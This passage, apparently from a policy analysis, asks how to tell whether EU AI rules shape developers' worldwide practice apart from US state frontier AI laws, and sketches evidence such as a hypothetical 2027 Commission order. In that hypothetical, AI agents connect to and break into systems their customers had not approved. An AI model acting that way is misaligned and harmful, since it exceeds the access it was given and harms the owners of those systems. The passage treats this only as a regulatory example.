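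Separating European from American influence on company practice will soon become harder. The EU's duties began on 2 August 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026, so developers were under the EU's duties alone for only five months. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as in effect a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as elsewhere. Once a developer must comply with all three, any safer practice it adopts worldwide could easily be a response to those laws rather than to the EU's.

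Smaller developers offer a better comparison. A company whose largest model used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations will normally have the EU's systemic-risk duties but none of the frontier duties in American state laws. If such companies improved safeguards for all their customers after the AI Office began asking about those safeguards, and similar companies that did not sell in Europe made no such change, state law would be unlikely to explain the improvement.

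The strongest evidence of EU influence would be a safeguard that a company adopted worldwide after the EU required it. Suppose that in March 2027 the Commission ordered a provider to stop its agents from connecting to systems the customer had not approved. The provider blocked such connections in the EU in April and in every other country in September, although no other law required it and some American customers complained. Suppose also that independent testers then found that the agents broke into fewer systems both inside and outside the EU. The timing would suggest that the EU order led to the worldwide block, the complaints would show that the block had drawbacks, and the tests would show that it reduced break-ins.

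A convincing case of influence through foreign law would begin with a bill outside the EU that included a requirement found only in EU rules, such as the Code's duty to assess harmful manipulation. The committee considering the bill would cite the Code in its records as the source of that requirement. A developer that had never signed the Code would then start testing for manipulation because of the new law, find a problem and fix it.
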